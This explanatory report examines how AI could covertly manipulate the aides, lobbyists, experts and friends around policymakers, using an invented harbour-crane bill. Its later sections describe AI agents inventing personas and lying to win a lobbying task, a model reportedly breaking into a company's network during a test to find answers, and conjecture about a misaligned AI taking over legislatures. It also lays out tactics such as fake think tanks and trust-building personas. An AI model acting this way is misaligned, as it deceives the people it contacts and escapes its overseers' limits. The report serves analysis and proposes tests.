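# AI Manipulation of Lobbyists, Advisers and Their Circles as a Route to Influence on Policy

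## Who stands between the public and a policy decision

Officials who vote on laws or write regulations rarely work out the details alone. They rely on staff, lobbyists, outside experts, former colleagues and friends for facts, wording and advice on whether a proposal is sound. Someone who wants to influence a policy secretly can therefore try to mislead these people rather than the official or the public. Such a campaign used to require much skilled labour for each person targeted. AI that writes fluently and corresponds on its own may reduce that labour, though people dispute by how much.

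An invented bill shows how these people can affect policy. A national legislature takes up a Harbour Cranes Bill. Many of the country's ports use cranes that a foreign manufacturer can service remotely, and the bill would give the ports three years to replace the control software. The chair of the transport committee decides what goes to a vote, and her committee aide writes the first draft. He knows nothing about cranes, so he calls a lobbyist for the port operators, who sends him a cost per crane and a timetable. An expert at a think tank (a research organisation that publishes on policy) testifies that only the remote-access function is dangerous, and offers a sentence limiting the bill to that function, which the aide pastes into the draft. A former colleague of the chair, now at a law firm, tells her that a similar bill failed six years ago because small ports could not afford it, and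 that an exemption for cranes already in service would win over four undecided members. The weekend before the vote, she asks an old friend who runs a haulage company what people on the docks think. He says they think the exemption is sensible. The bill passes with the exemption.

Nobody in that story has done anything wrong. But the exemption lets the manufacturer's software keep running in every existing crane, and the manufacturer would have paid a great deal for it. If the company had secretly led even two of these people to their opinions, the chair would not have noticed any difference.

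A decision-maker is an official who can decide or vote on a policy, such as the chair, a minister or a regulator. An intermediary is anyone whose information or advice reaches a decision-maker, including friends as well as lobbyists. A sponsor is the state, company, movement or other actor on whose behalf someone runs a campaign. In this report, the term never means the legislator who introduces a bill. An influence operation is an organised attempt to change opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind it. It may use a persona, which is an invented or impersonated identity, or a front organisation, which is a think tank, charity, firm or news outlet that hides its sponsor. Intermediaries are worth targeting because they already have access, meaning they can get a decision-maker's time and attention.

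### Manipulation, argument, bribes and break-ins

Most attempts to influence the chair are open. The port operators' lobbyist tells her whom he works for, and she discounts his cost figures accordingly. Manipulation, by contrast, is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously weighs, and manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weak spots to avoid scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes manipulation as changing beliefs or behaviour without people's "full awareness or consent".

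A true argument from a hidden sponsor is harder to classify, but it counts as manipulation. Suppose the think-tank expert receives accurate figures on crane safety from someone who claims to be a port engineer but works for the manufacturer. She can check every figure, as she could in an open argument, but if she had known the source, she would also have asked who chose the years and which accidents were left out. People who deal in advice judge a claim partly by its source, and a false identity keeps them from doing that properly. A careful operation would probably prefer this method to making false claims, because only the sender's identity is false.

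Bribery and blackmail leave the target's judgement intact. An aide who takes money to insert an exemption knows he is doing it for the money, and investigators can look for the payment. An aide who is deceived into inserting it has received no payment and will defend the exemption sincerely. Hacking targets machines and accounts, and need not change anyone's mind.

In practice, manipulation, hacking and payment overlap. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a group that impersonated other people to approach American policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. The targets worked at think tanks, at universities and in the legal sector, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). The group used manipulation to attempt a break-in, and a stolen mailbox in turn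 provides good material for the next impersonation. Payment can also involve deception, as when a front organisation hires an honest lobbyist who argues openly, for an ordinary fee, but is mistaken about who the client is.

European rules define the category more widely. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which appears among the *AI Act Documents*, lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It includes persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting, and specifically mentions multi-turn exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The clause plainly covers the committee chair. Her aide and her friend are not a large population or, strictly, high-stakes decision-makers, but a developer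 could fairly read the clause as covering a campaign that reaches her through them.

### Three routes to an adviser

An operation can deceive the intermediary directly. For example, someone using a false identity might write to a committee aide as a port engineer, or a front organisation might invite an expert to join a study. The people an operation draws in may believe everything they say. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a research centre that Russian operatives appear to have controlled through a fabricated identity. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local researchers seem to have worked in good faith, unaware of who controlled it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked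 institute that skipped recruitment and listed real experts without their agreement.

An AI system can also deceive the people around the intermediary. The friend with the haulage company has no press officer and no reason to expect that anyone would try to manipulate him. If he is convinced that people at the docks are content, he can tell the chair so sincerely, and she has trusted him for decades. The manipulator has less control this way, because the friend may garble the message or never mention it. One of the 272 experts polled for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made the general point that an organisation is exposed to disinformation and influence whenever "the humans inside" it are.

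Manipulation can also corrupt the information that the intermediary consults, which requires no contact with anybody. The aide searches for crane accidents and opens the first report he finds, or asks an AI assistant to summarise the evidence. A sponsor can plant such reports and copy them across the web until search engines and large language models (LLMs) pick them up. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call this "LLM grooming". They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates its articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to read and get few visitors. They infer that the articles are meant mainly for crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI systems. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, described a fake American think tank that published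 more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently to sway search engines and AI assistants. A marketing firm had set it up on Israel's behalf. The design of such sites is decent evidence of what their makers intend, but it doesn't show whether the aide's assistant will repeat the planted claim.

### When repetition passes for confirmation

A single planted claim is weak because any competent aide looks for a second source. A coordinated campaign repeats the claim through several sources that appear independent, so that the target mistakes repetition for confirmation.

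Suppose the chair starts at even odds that the exemption is safe, and that each source is twice as likely to speak well of it if it is safe as if it is not. Each independent favourable opinion then doubles the odds. If the lobbyist, the expert, the former colleague and the friend all reach favourable opinions independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If all four are repeating one honest source, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. If that source is a sponsor who would have called the exemption safe whatever the facts, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. The chair hears the same four opinions in each case, so she cannot tell from them alone which probability is right.

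Schroeder and colleagues also stress independence. They note that pooled judgements can beat those of experts only if people form them separately. When one operator controls "seemingly independent voices", the judgements appear separate but are not. Burtell and Woodside (2023) add in *Artificial Influence* that people misjudge how popular a view is and tend to conform to the view they think others hold, so a false impression of popularity can become partly true.

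Both papers deal with the general public and crowds of social media accounts. A committee office hears from perhaps a handful of people about cranes, so there are far fewer voices to fake, but the aide can also phone each of them. Coordination is not suspect in itself, since trade associations often give their members common talking points. Staff who know that five letters come from one association should count them as one.

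### Opinion leaders

The idea that influence passes through well-placed acquaintances is much older than the internet. In the 1940s and 1950s, the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld developed the idea of a "two-step flow of communication", in which ideas go from newspapers and radio to an attentive minority, and from that minority to everyone else. In *Personal Influence*, Katz and Lazarsfeld (1955) reported a study of this process in everyday decisions about public affairs, fashion, films and shopping in Decatur, Illinois. They called the people in the middle opinion leaders, meaning only "individuals who were likely to influence other persons in their immediate environment". In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz (1957) reviewed successive tests of the hypothesis and judged that it had been largely corroborated and considerably refined.

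Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, doubted that opinion leaders matter as much as marketing researchers believed. They simulated populations in which each person adopts a new choice once a large enough share of the people who influence them has adopted it. They then compared cascades started by someone in the top tenth for influence with cascades started by an average person. Under most conditions, the influential starters were only modestly more important. Large cascades needed a critical mass of easily influenced people who influenced one another.

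This result mostly does not apply to lobbyists and aides. Watts and Dodds asked who can set off a change across a whole population. In the harbour bill, influence flows from several intermediaries to one decision-maker, and the manufacturer needs only an amendment, not a cascade. Their more general warning still applies, because showing that someone sways the people nearby does not show that he caused the outcome. The opinion leaders of Decatur had only informal standing, as the friend does, whereas the aide writes the text.

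### What a language model and an agent can do

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of it. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a memory, which let it carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. These systems can do work that once needed staff. They can infer what a person cares about from their publications, posts and statements at hearings, write as a port engineer or a retired official would, and keep many correspondences going for months without confusing who told whom what.

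Schroeder and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, a "swarm" of agents that keep lasting identities, vary their tone, map social networks and adapt to replies. They argue that a single operator could run thousands of personas. They present the harms as conditional. They write mainly about social media, but lasting identity and memory matter at least as much in a private exchange with one aide.

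Earlier systems had already shown parts of the skill. Burtell and Woodside report that Cicero, an agent built by Meta, came first in 2022 in an eight-game online tournament of Diplomacy, a strategy game that depends on private negotiation. Its 21 human opponents learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with a machine. Burtell and Woodside also cite an in-house study of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, whose users averaged 23 conversational turns a session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. However, Xiaoice's users wanted company, so the result may not apply to a committee aide, who opens mail for other reasons.

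The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that in experiments AI systems are often at least as effective as non-expert people at changing others' views, and that longer and more personal contact makes their content more persuasive. Evidence from real settings remains limited. Covert campaigns aimed at the public have had discouraging results for their sponsors. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost of human labour, a limit that AI can remove. But the messages may simply have been ineffective, in which case sending more would not have helped. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that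 their effect on public opinion remains in question. It is hard to infer from either explanation how well a long correspondence with a single adviser would work. Fluent writing also cannot give a persona a past that other people remember, so someone posing as a port engineer is less convincing if nobody at any port has met them.

### Three views

Some people argue that intermediaries are the easier target because they are few, short of time, reliant on outside information, and less closely guarded than ministers. In their view, the main obstacle was always the work of courting each one, which AI removes.

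Others think policy professionals are hard to manipulate. Lobbyists and staff expect people to try to influence them, know one another, and ask who is paying. According to some theories of lobbying, lobbyists also mostly help legislators who already agree with them. If so, a misled lobbyist changes few votes.

A third group would focus on the AI assistant that the aide uses to find sources and draft the briefing, rather than on the friendships or the false engineers. They see the assistant as the weak point because whoever shapes its answers doesn't need to win anyone's trust.

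These views differ on questions of fact. One is whether the people around the chair change her decisions or only give her reasons for what she would have done anyway. Studies of lobbying bear on this, as does research on elite capture, in which a small, well-placed group turns public decisions to its own benefit. Another is whether a machine can persuade someone who knows the subject and has a reputation to lose, since most persuasion experiments recruit ordinary members of the public. It also matters whether a claim planted with the haulier would reach the chair intact, and how many hauliers a sponsor would have to target before one brought it up. The optimists about professionals also rely on somebody noticing, which in the harbour case would require a busy aide to ring the port and ask for the engineer by name.

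## The case that intermediaries are the easier target

Much of this case comes from Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they published *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* in the *New York Times*. People already worried about automated programs flooding regulators with comments, because such programs had apparently sent at least a million to an American regulator during a dispute over internet rules. Sanders and Schneier thought choosing targets carefully would be more dangerous. They imagined a system that could identify the legislators and influential outsiders who were the weak points in a policy process, then approach them through direct messages, publicity or bargaining.

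They have since developed the idea in further essays and a book. They do not set out the whole case that advisers are easier to manipulate than officials, and much of what they describe is ordinary lobbying done faster. But most of the pieces are there, and together with an early experiment on automated lobbying they make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a few people have much effect on any given decision.
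2. Their jobs, interests and contacts are largely public.
3. AI makes it cheap to research each of them and to keep up a long correspondence.
4. A message that reaches a decision-maker through someone she trusts does not reveal its sponsor.
5. A small change in wording can be worth a great deal, so the sponsor needs only a small success.

If all of this is true, the crane manufacturer should leave the voters and the committee chair alone and write to her aide.

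### Few people, mostly on the public record

Sanders and Schneier suggested that an AI system might look for members of Congress who have influence with their leaders but have a low profile, so few people compete for their attention. It could then find the interest group that most affects such a member's public positions and concentrate on that group rather than on the member.

Legislators who have few staff or work part-time depend most on outsiders, including for the wording of bills. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites a study of bills in American state legislatures, which found that the legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills.

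Their technical paper, *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021), explains how a machine might represent all this. They use "hacking" to mean following a system's rules while defeating their purpose, as people do when they exploit a tax loophole. They describe a legislature as a network of people and organisations linked by their relationships. A program trained on enough examples could estimate which links were missing from the record. For instance, two politicians who keep acting alike for no obvious reason may be in touch. Someone who could not reach an official might then find a third party who could.

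Sanders and Schneier acknowledged that a system usually needs thousands of known relationships to learn to predict others, and thousands of networks to learn to predict the outcome for a whole network. They knew of no dataset built for this, although they thought someone could assemble one from legislative records. In the near term, they worried more about people using AI for narrower tasks, such as sorting through stolen messages. General-purpose language models have since reduced the need for a specially trained system, because anyone can ask one to read hearing transcripts and list who testified. The Chinese company GoLaxy has reportedly compiled profiles of American politicians.

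Public records identify some intermediaries much better than others. A sponsor could find the aide, the lobbyist and the think-tank expert in the harbour story through committee lists, lobbying registers and witness lists. The friend with the haulage company is in none of them, and a register does not show whose calls the chair returns. Researchers could test how much public documents reveal by using them to reconstruct the circles around some retired legislators, then asking the legislators whom they had listened to on particular bills. If the reconstructions missed most of the names, the argument would fail for private advisers, though perhaps not for staff.

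The claim that few people matter has a similar problem. The four people who shaped the harbour bill are easy to identify after it has passed, but a sponsor has to pick them beforehand, when the chair may not yet know whom she will ask. And if decisions came out much the same whoever gave the advice, finding the right advisers would be worth little.

### From Nay's experiment to current models

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether AI can do the research is almost four years old. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked whether OpenAI's models could tell which bills in Congress mattered to which companies. For each bill and company, the model received the bill's title, summary and subject headings, and the business description from the company's annual filing. It had to answer yes or no, explain its answer and rate its confidence up to 100.

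Nay had the correct answers for 485 pairs. Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company in question, so a program that always answered no would have been right 70.9 per cent of the time. The newest model, text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, scored 75.1 per cent, which is about 20 more correct answers. Its immediate predecessor scored 52.2 per cent. Nay took the jump as a sign that performance would keep improving.

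When the model classified a bill as relevant, it also drafted a letter asking the bill's author for changes. One letter, written on behalf of the drug company Alkermes, concerned a bill to make the government's Medicare programme negotiate drug prices. The first draft warmly supported the bill, which the company's lobbyist would have been unlikely to do. Nay then told the model that companies want profits and instructed it to present its suggestions as serving broader purposes. The second draft praised the bill's aims and asked negotiators to take research and marketing costs into account. So a model from 2022 would already disguise a commercial motive when instructed to, though it first had to be told what the motive was.

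Those scores are now out of date. Nay's model had to shorten the longest bill summaries before it could process them, and Nay left out the full text of bills partly because of the expense. By January 2025, Sanders and Schneier were describing systems that reason over thousands of pages at once. In *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), Schneier cited researchers who had used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law that, to the researchers' knowledge, no one had recorded before. Finding an unnoticed gap in a statute is much harder than seeing that a drug-pricing bill concerns a drug company. A model's understanding of legislation would not hold back a sponsor today.

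Nay did not measure whether any of the letters would have worked. The study involved no congressional offices, and nobody in it had to decide whether to answer a stranger. Persuasion experiments on the general public do not establish whether the letters would have worked either.

### Getting into the circle

Schroeder and colleagues' account of AI swarms adds most to the part of the argument about long correspondence. Once the agents in a swarm have mapped a network, they could identify its important communities, enter each with appeals written for it, and stay for a long time, gradually shifting the conversation. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the agents would not need a central position and could work from the edges of the network, where political mobilisation often begins.

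On social media, software can see who follows whom, and almost anyone can join a discussion. Policy circles partly work the same way. Experts comment on one another's drafts online, and a newcomer who sends useful corrections for six months might well become a familiar name. Much of the rest happens in person, where an AI agent cannot take part. Schroeder and colleagues also expect some people to retreat into smaller, private groups as they lose trust in what they read online, which would make entry harder.

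The argument depends on labour having been the main obstacle to courting advisers one by one. This is plausible for the research, which used to take an analyst days, but less clear for the correspondence. If the main limit is the aide's attention, quicker writing could make matters worse for the sponsor, because every other sponsor can write faster too and the aide will answer fewer strangers. Records of real operations could settle this. If operators with capable models still lost most of their correspondents after a message or two, then labour was not the main obstacle to the correspondence.

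### A messenger who does not know the sponsor

Sanders and Schneier noticed that going through a third party not only extends an operator's reach but also lets the operator put pressure on an official without revealing who is behind it or leaving any sign of direct contact. They were thinking of coercion, including blackmail. Deception would attract less attention, since a deceived adviser has nothing to report to the police.

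Sincere people can advance a purpose that is not theirs. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2023) describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data collected from schoolchildren online. The bill appealed to education advocates who cared about privacy. According to Sanders and Schneier, a legislator had introduced it at the request of Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Such supporters are valuable to a sponsor because, like these advocates, they have good reasons of their own that don't depend on the sponsor's interests.

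No AI was involved, and Microsoft's role became known. But a sponsor may not mind being exposed eventually, because the secret only has to last until the vote.

Trust also has limits, which people who make this argument tend to overlook. The chair trusts her old friend to be honest and to know the docks. She may not trust his opinion on control software, and if he suddenly had a detailed one, she might ask where he got it. A sponsor using him would have to stick to things he could plausibly have heard. A sponsor using the aide wouldn't have that restriction, but the aide has professional reasons to ask where a figure comes from. Interviews or drafting records could show how often staff trace a claim to its origin before it goes into a bill. If they usually do, passing the claim through a trusted messenger does very little to hide its source.

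### Microlegislation

The political scientist Amy McKay coined the word "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways a reader would not expect. The exemption for cranes already in service would be an example. A real example is a delay in Medicare pricing that the *New York Times* described in January 2013 as a political win for the drug maker Amgen. Don McCanne, a doctor writing for the advocacy group Physicians for a National Health Program, called it a half-billion-dollar gift from taxpayers. Someone reading a long bill in a hurry would take a postponed date for a routine change.

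Sanders and Schneier thought that AI could produce many such changes. A language model would propose amendments and estimate whether a human reader would notice their significance. An economic model would estimate what each amendment was worth to the client, and another program would plan how to get the best ones adopted. In 2023 they considered the economic part the hardest, because it requires turning legal language into figures. They said that the use of such systems by wealthy interests was hypothetical, although the separate technologies existed. In describing their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy*, the publisher said that powerful players were already using AI to increase their influence.

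Sanders and Schneier wrote that their imagined tools could supply neither access nor money, and that human lobbyists would still have to lobby in person. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of the book, reports that its chapter on negotiating legislation describes AI helping to decide which legislators should receive lobbyists' donations. The case that manipulation could replace payment depends entirely on a claim that Sanders and Schneier do not make, which is that a deceived intermediary can provide access for free.

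McKay's own research gives some reason for doubt. According to the University of Exeter, she used plagiarism-detection software, among other methods, to compare the written requests of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee during the 2009 health reform. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay found that lobbyists who had hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others who lobbied the committee to see their requests introduced as amendments. The hosts may already have been closer to those senators, so the money need not explain the whole difference. Still, if even well-drafted requests from people who give nothing and know nobody hardly ever get in, good wording is not enough. The manufacturer's best reply would be that the aide in the harbour story pasted in an expert's sentence because it solved his problem, not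 because anyone had paid him.

The value of a planted clause also depends on whether anyone removes it and how courts interpret it. The researchers who studied German law acknowledge that courts deal with most such exploits through interpretation. Schneier pointed out in an August 2026 conference speech, published as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, that a legislator, a watchdog or a reporter could use the same technology to look for loopholes before a bill passes. But someone then has to remove the loopholes they find, and lobbyists may have put them there on purpose. Schneier expected AI to find loopholes in finance first and in tax law next, with legislative procedure "further out".

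A fair test would be to give committee staff realistic draft bills with small, valuable changes hidden in them, along with current AI tools and the usual deadline. If the staff found nearly all of the changes and understood whom they benefited, microlegislation would be a poor reason to target intermediaries.

### Who the sponsor might be

Companies have the most obvious motive, since they can estimate how much money a clause is worth to them. But they also have lawful ways to get the clause, and a firm with good lobbyists may see little point in risking a scandal. Deception is more attractive to a sponsor whose open support would cause the proposal to fail, such as a foreign state or the crane manufacturer. A political movement might be tempted because it has conviction and volunteers but cannot afford lobbyists.

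Sanders and Schneier expect the powerful to gain most. Sanders told Jacobsen (2025), in an interview about *Rewiring Democracy*, that AI magnifies whatever power its user already has, although weaker groups can benefit too. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that deception can replace access. It holds if money and insiders still decide outcomes, but if a well-made persona can win over an aide without either, outsiders gain most because they had no other access. Nay saw a hopeful version of this, in which cheaper lobbying helps charities and individual citizens, but thought campaign donations arguably mattered more than anything a language model could write.

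AI may also weaken the intermediaries' position. Sanders told Jacobsen that AI could help legislators with few resources draft bills with fewer strings attached than a lobbyist's model text. A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, has already used ChatGPT to write a law on water infrastructure. If many offices do the same, manipulators will gain less from misleading the people who used to supply the wording.

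Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, consider a sponsor that is itself a malevolent AI system. They conclude that it would seek control of legislatures through lobbying because this would take less time and energy than other means. They rely on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's work on money in politics for the claim that 0.05 per cent of Americans can consistently pass laws against the will of the majority. They also imagine such a system running companies without the employees knowing that it is in control. Their main concern is AI deliberately built to do harm. Other writers worry more about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers never intended, and the reasoning about lobbying would apply equally to those. This reasoning remains conjecture, as Pistono and Yampolskiy offer no evidence that a system with such aims would prefer lobbying to theft, for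 example.

Nay had a less dramatic worry that doesn't depend on an AI having its own aims. Firms have reason to supervise automated lobbying less and less, because supervision is expensive. Thousands of machine-written letters could then nudge policy towards outcomes that look reasonable but neither citizens nor the firms' own human lobbyists would have asked for.

A third possibility lies between these two, and recent events make it easier to take seriously. Schneier compares current AI agents to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher didn't want. An agent asked to get a refund might send the shop a legal threat on a fake letterhead. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the network of Hugging Face, an AI company, apparently to look for the test's answers. If an honest lobbying firm told an agent to get the crane exemption adopted, the agent might invent a port engineer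 to write to the aide. The firm would then be running an influence operation without knowing it. This seems the most likely way for an AI system to start one, because it takes only a loosely worded task. Developers could check for this behavior by giving agents lobbying assignments that are hard to complete honestly and watching whether they lie to the people they contact.

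## The case that policy professionals are hard to manipulate

People who doubt that AI could manipulate many advisers can draw on two kinds of research. Political scientists have found that much of what lobbyists do for legislators is not persuasion, and communication researchers have studied why propaganda so often fails to change minds. Few of these researchers were considering cases like a fake port engineer writing to a committee aide, so the sceptical case has to extend their findings a little.

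### Three theories of lobbying

Exchange theories treat lobbying as a trade, usually of campaign contributions for votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed to three problems with this idea. Either side can take what it was promised and then not deliver, because nobody will enforce the bargain. The prices are also oddly low. They reviewed work by Thomas Stratmann, who had estimated that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. Groups also gave most to legislators who already agreed with them.

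Informational theories of lobbying assume that the lobbyist knows something the legislator doesn't, such as what her voters think or what a policy would do, and changes her position by telling her. The problem is that he gains by shading the truth, and she knows it. These theories also imply that undecided legislators should get the most attention. But in a 1963 study of American trade policy, Bauer, Pool and Dexter found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on firm supporters, and later research mostly supported this finding.

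Hall and Deardorff proposed the legislative subsidy theory to explain this pattern. On their account, lobbyists mainly give research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their aims, and those legislators then do more of what they wanted to do anyway.

A covert sponsor's persona cannot easily offer donations, which rules out most of the influence described by the exchange theory. Under the informational theory, the persona has to be believed. Under the subsidy theory, it can be very helpful without changing anyone's mind.

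### How the subsidy model works

Hall and Deardorff made five assumptions:

1. A legislator has to work at an issue to have much influence on it.
2. Her time, staff and information are limited.
3. She cares about several issues at once.
4. She cares about some of them more than others.
5. Lobbyists specialise, so they can supply in half an hour what her office would need many hours to learn.

Suppose two legislators both want safer port cranes, and each has 100 hours to spend. The keener one spends 60 of those hours on cranes and the other spends 10. A lobbyist offers each of them an hour of free work on cranes.

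If the lobbyist's help has no strings attached, such as material for a speech the legislator was going to give anyway, it frees some of her time. In the model, she divides that time among her issues in the same proportions as before. An hour of help therefore adds 0.6 hours' worth of progress on cranes from the keen legislator and only 0.1 from the lukewarm one, so the lobbyist should help the keen one.

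Hall and Deardorff thought a matching grant was more realistic. A lobbyist cannot introduce an amendment or call in a favour from a colleague, so his work is useful only if the legislator's office works alongside him. When she likes an idea he offers, she tells her aide to drop other work and help. Progress on cranes now takes her less effort than progress on anything else, which encourages her to spend more of her own time on it. If an hour of work is equally productive on every issue, their appendix implies that each hour of a small matching grant adds *s* + σ(1 − *s*) hours' worth of progress on the issue. Here *s* is the share of effort she already gives the issue, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily she gives up progress on other issues to get more on this one.

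| Extra progress on cranes per hour of help | Lukewarm ally (*s* = 0.1) | Keen ally (*s* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| No strings attached | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Matching, σ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Matching, σ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Matching, σ = 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Lobbyists give no help to opponents, who would use it against them, and little to undecided legislators, who might waste it. They especially prefer to help committee leaders who share their views, because an hour of a leader's effort achieves more. Hall and Deardorff accepted that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds directly, but expected this only when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the outcome is in doubt. They thought these conditions rarely occur together.

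This is a strong reason to think manipulation would be difficult. An opponent of the crane manufacturer takes advice mostly from lobbyists who also oppose it. To win her over, the company would first have to win over those lobbyists, whose clients pay them to hold their position. If the company already has allies, it can help them openly. How much lobbying of any kind changes decisions is a separate empirical question.

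The bottom row of the table weakens the sceptics' case. Hall and Deardorff based their claim that lobbyists favour the strongest allies on unconditional help. With matching help and σ above 1, the lukewarm ally is the better recipient, so a false helper would not need to find someone already devoted to cranes. Generous help on one issue would also pull effort away from the rest. A sponsor who wanted the crane bill neglected could offer the chair excellent research on rail safety. Hall and Deardorff joked that nobody could take resources away from a legislator's office "short of, say, kidnapping the staff", but their own equations allow help on one issue to draw those resources away from another. They offered no estimate of σ, though, and suspected that only lobbyists who knew a legislator well could judge it, so an outsider would have to guess.

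### Free research from a false friend

The subsidy theory depends on legislators knowing what a group wants. Hall and Deardorff argued that legislators usually do know, because most groups have committed to a public position through past testimony, reports, press releases and websites. That was a fair assumption in 2006, when such a record took years to build, but the fake think tank that Orr Bueno described had a long list of publications within days.

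A legislative subsidy can therefore be faked. An aide who already wants safer cranes will welcome a free study from a new centre for port security, and because the centre seems to agree with him, he has little reason to ask who paid for it. Donations are not essential. Hall and Deardorff noted that legislators' offices regularly seek out think tanks and charities with no campaign money and few members, because their research is useful. This partly answers the worry, raised by McKay's work on fundraisers, that nobody can achieve much without donating.

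Sceptics can reply that such groups are welcomed because of their record of accuracy, which a new centre lacks. They can also say that helping an ally do what she already intended is hardly manipulation, whoever pays. The sponsor gains from deception only where its purpose differs from hers. But Hall and Deardorff acknowledged that allies can share an aim and still disagree about a particular policy, and that deception may then return. The exemption for existing cranes is such a case, since the aide and the centre would both say they wanted safe cranes.

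Hall and Miler extended the theory to the oversight of government agencies, arguing that lobbyists also subsidise legislators who challenge an agency's actions. So a front organisation that missed its chance to influence the harbour bill in committee could still give a sympathetic legislator questions to put to the ports regulator while the regulator writes the detailed rules.

### What a lobbyist loses by lying

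Under the informational theory, the sceptics' case depends on lobbyists' need to protect their reputations. Hall and Deardorff wrote that attempts to deceive legislators are uncommon because "lying can ruin a lobbyist", and even milder evasions can lose them access.

Suppose the port operators' lobbyist could earn a $200,000 bonus by giving the committee a false cost figure, and would keep the bonus even if someone exposed him. Exposure would end his access to the committee, which is worth $150,000 a year to him and which he otherwise expects to keep for ten more years, so it would cost him $1.5 million. Lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 13 per cent, and he would be rash to count on that when rival lobbyists read his figures. A stranger has no access to lose, so the same lie would pay however likely exposure was.

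An aide can allow for a lobbyist's bias without catching him in a lie. Suppose the aide thinks a proposed exemption is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and will add it to the draft only if he is at least 80 per cent sure it is safe. The aide knows that the lobbyist always recommends a safe exemption and recommends an unsafe one a tenth of the time. The lobbyist's recommendation therefore raises the aide's confidence to about 91 per cent, which is enough for him to add the exemption. A letter from a stranger known to praise the exemption whether or not it is safe would leave his estimate unchanged.

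In practice the aide cannot tell false engineers from real ones. If the real ones report honestly and the false ones always recommend the exemption, he can act on a stranger's recommendation as long as no more than a quarter of them are false. When a quarter are false, the recommendation raises his confidence to 80 per cent, but when half are false, it raises it only to 67 per cent.

AI could therefore make fake expert letters less persuasive by making them easy to write. A detailed technical letter used to be decent evidence that its author knew about cranes, because an engineer could write it in an evening and an impostor might need weeks. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is harder to fake than to send honestly. A language model removes most of that difference. Once aides realise this, they will probably stop treating a well-informed letter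 as evidence of expertise and go back to relying on people they know. Real engineers who know nobody in the capital would lose influence too.

This argument works only once fakes are common or aides believe they are. A campaign against one committee adds a few personas to the aide's correspondence, perhaps well under a quarter of the strangers who write to him, so he would go on believing strangers for the same good reason as before.

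Reputation is also weaker protection near the end of a career. If the lobbyist expects to retire in a year, exposure costs him $150,000, which is less than the bonus, so lying pays even if he is certain to be caught. A sponsor can also avoid risking a reputation by impersonating someone who has a good one, as the hackers did when they posed as former American officials. Or it can give the false figure to the honest lobbyist, who will believe it and pass it on. He has some reason to check it first, but how much depends on whether the committee would blame him for an innocent mistake.

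A persona might also earn a reputation of its own. The communication researchers Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that people trust scientists and journalists largely because they have shown themselves competent and reliable. A persona that answered the aide's questions correctly for a year would have shown the same. Paying a human analyst to do this for one aide might have cost more than the clause was worth, but an AI agent can do it cheaply. The sponsor can then use up that trust on a single false sentence. Of the replies to the argument from reputation, this one seems the hardest to answer, although the sponsor must first provide a year of honest help and hope that the aide still handles the subject by then.

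### Attention, trust and distribution

Sceptics of AI propaganda point out that writing the material was never the difficult part. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, including the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta, examined how language models might change propaganda campaigns. According to a later summary by the network-analysis company Graphika, they predicted more operators, larger campaigns and more persuasive material that would be harder to discover.

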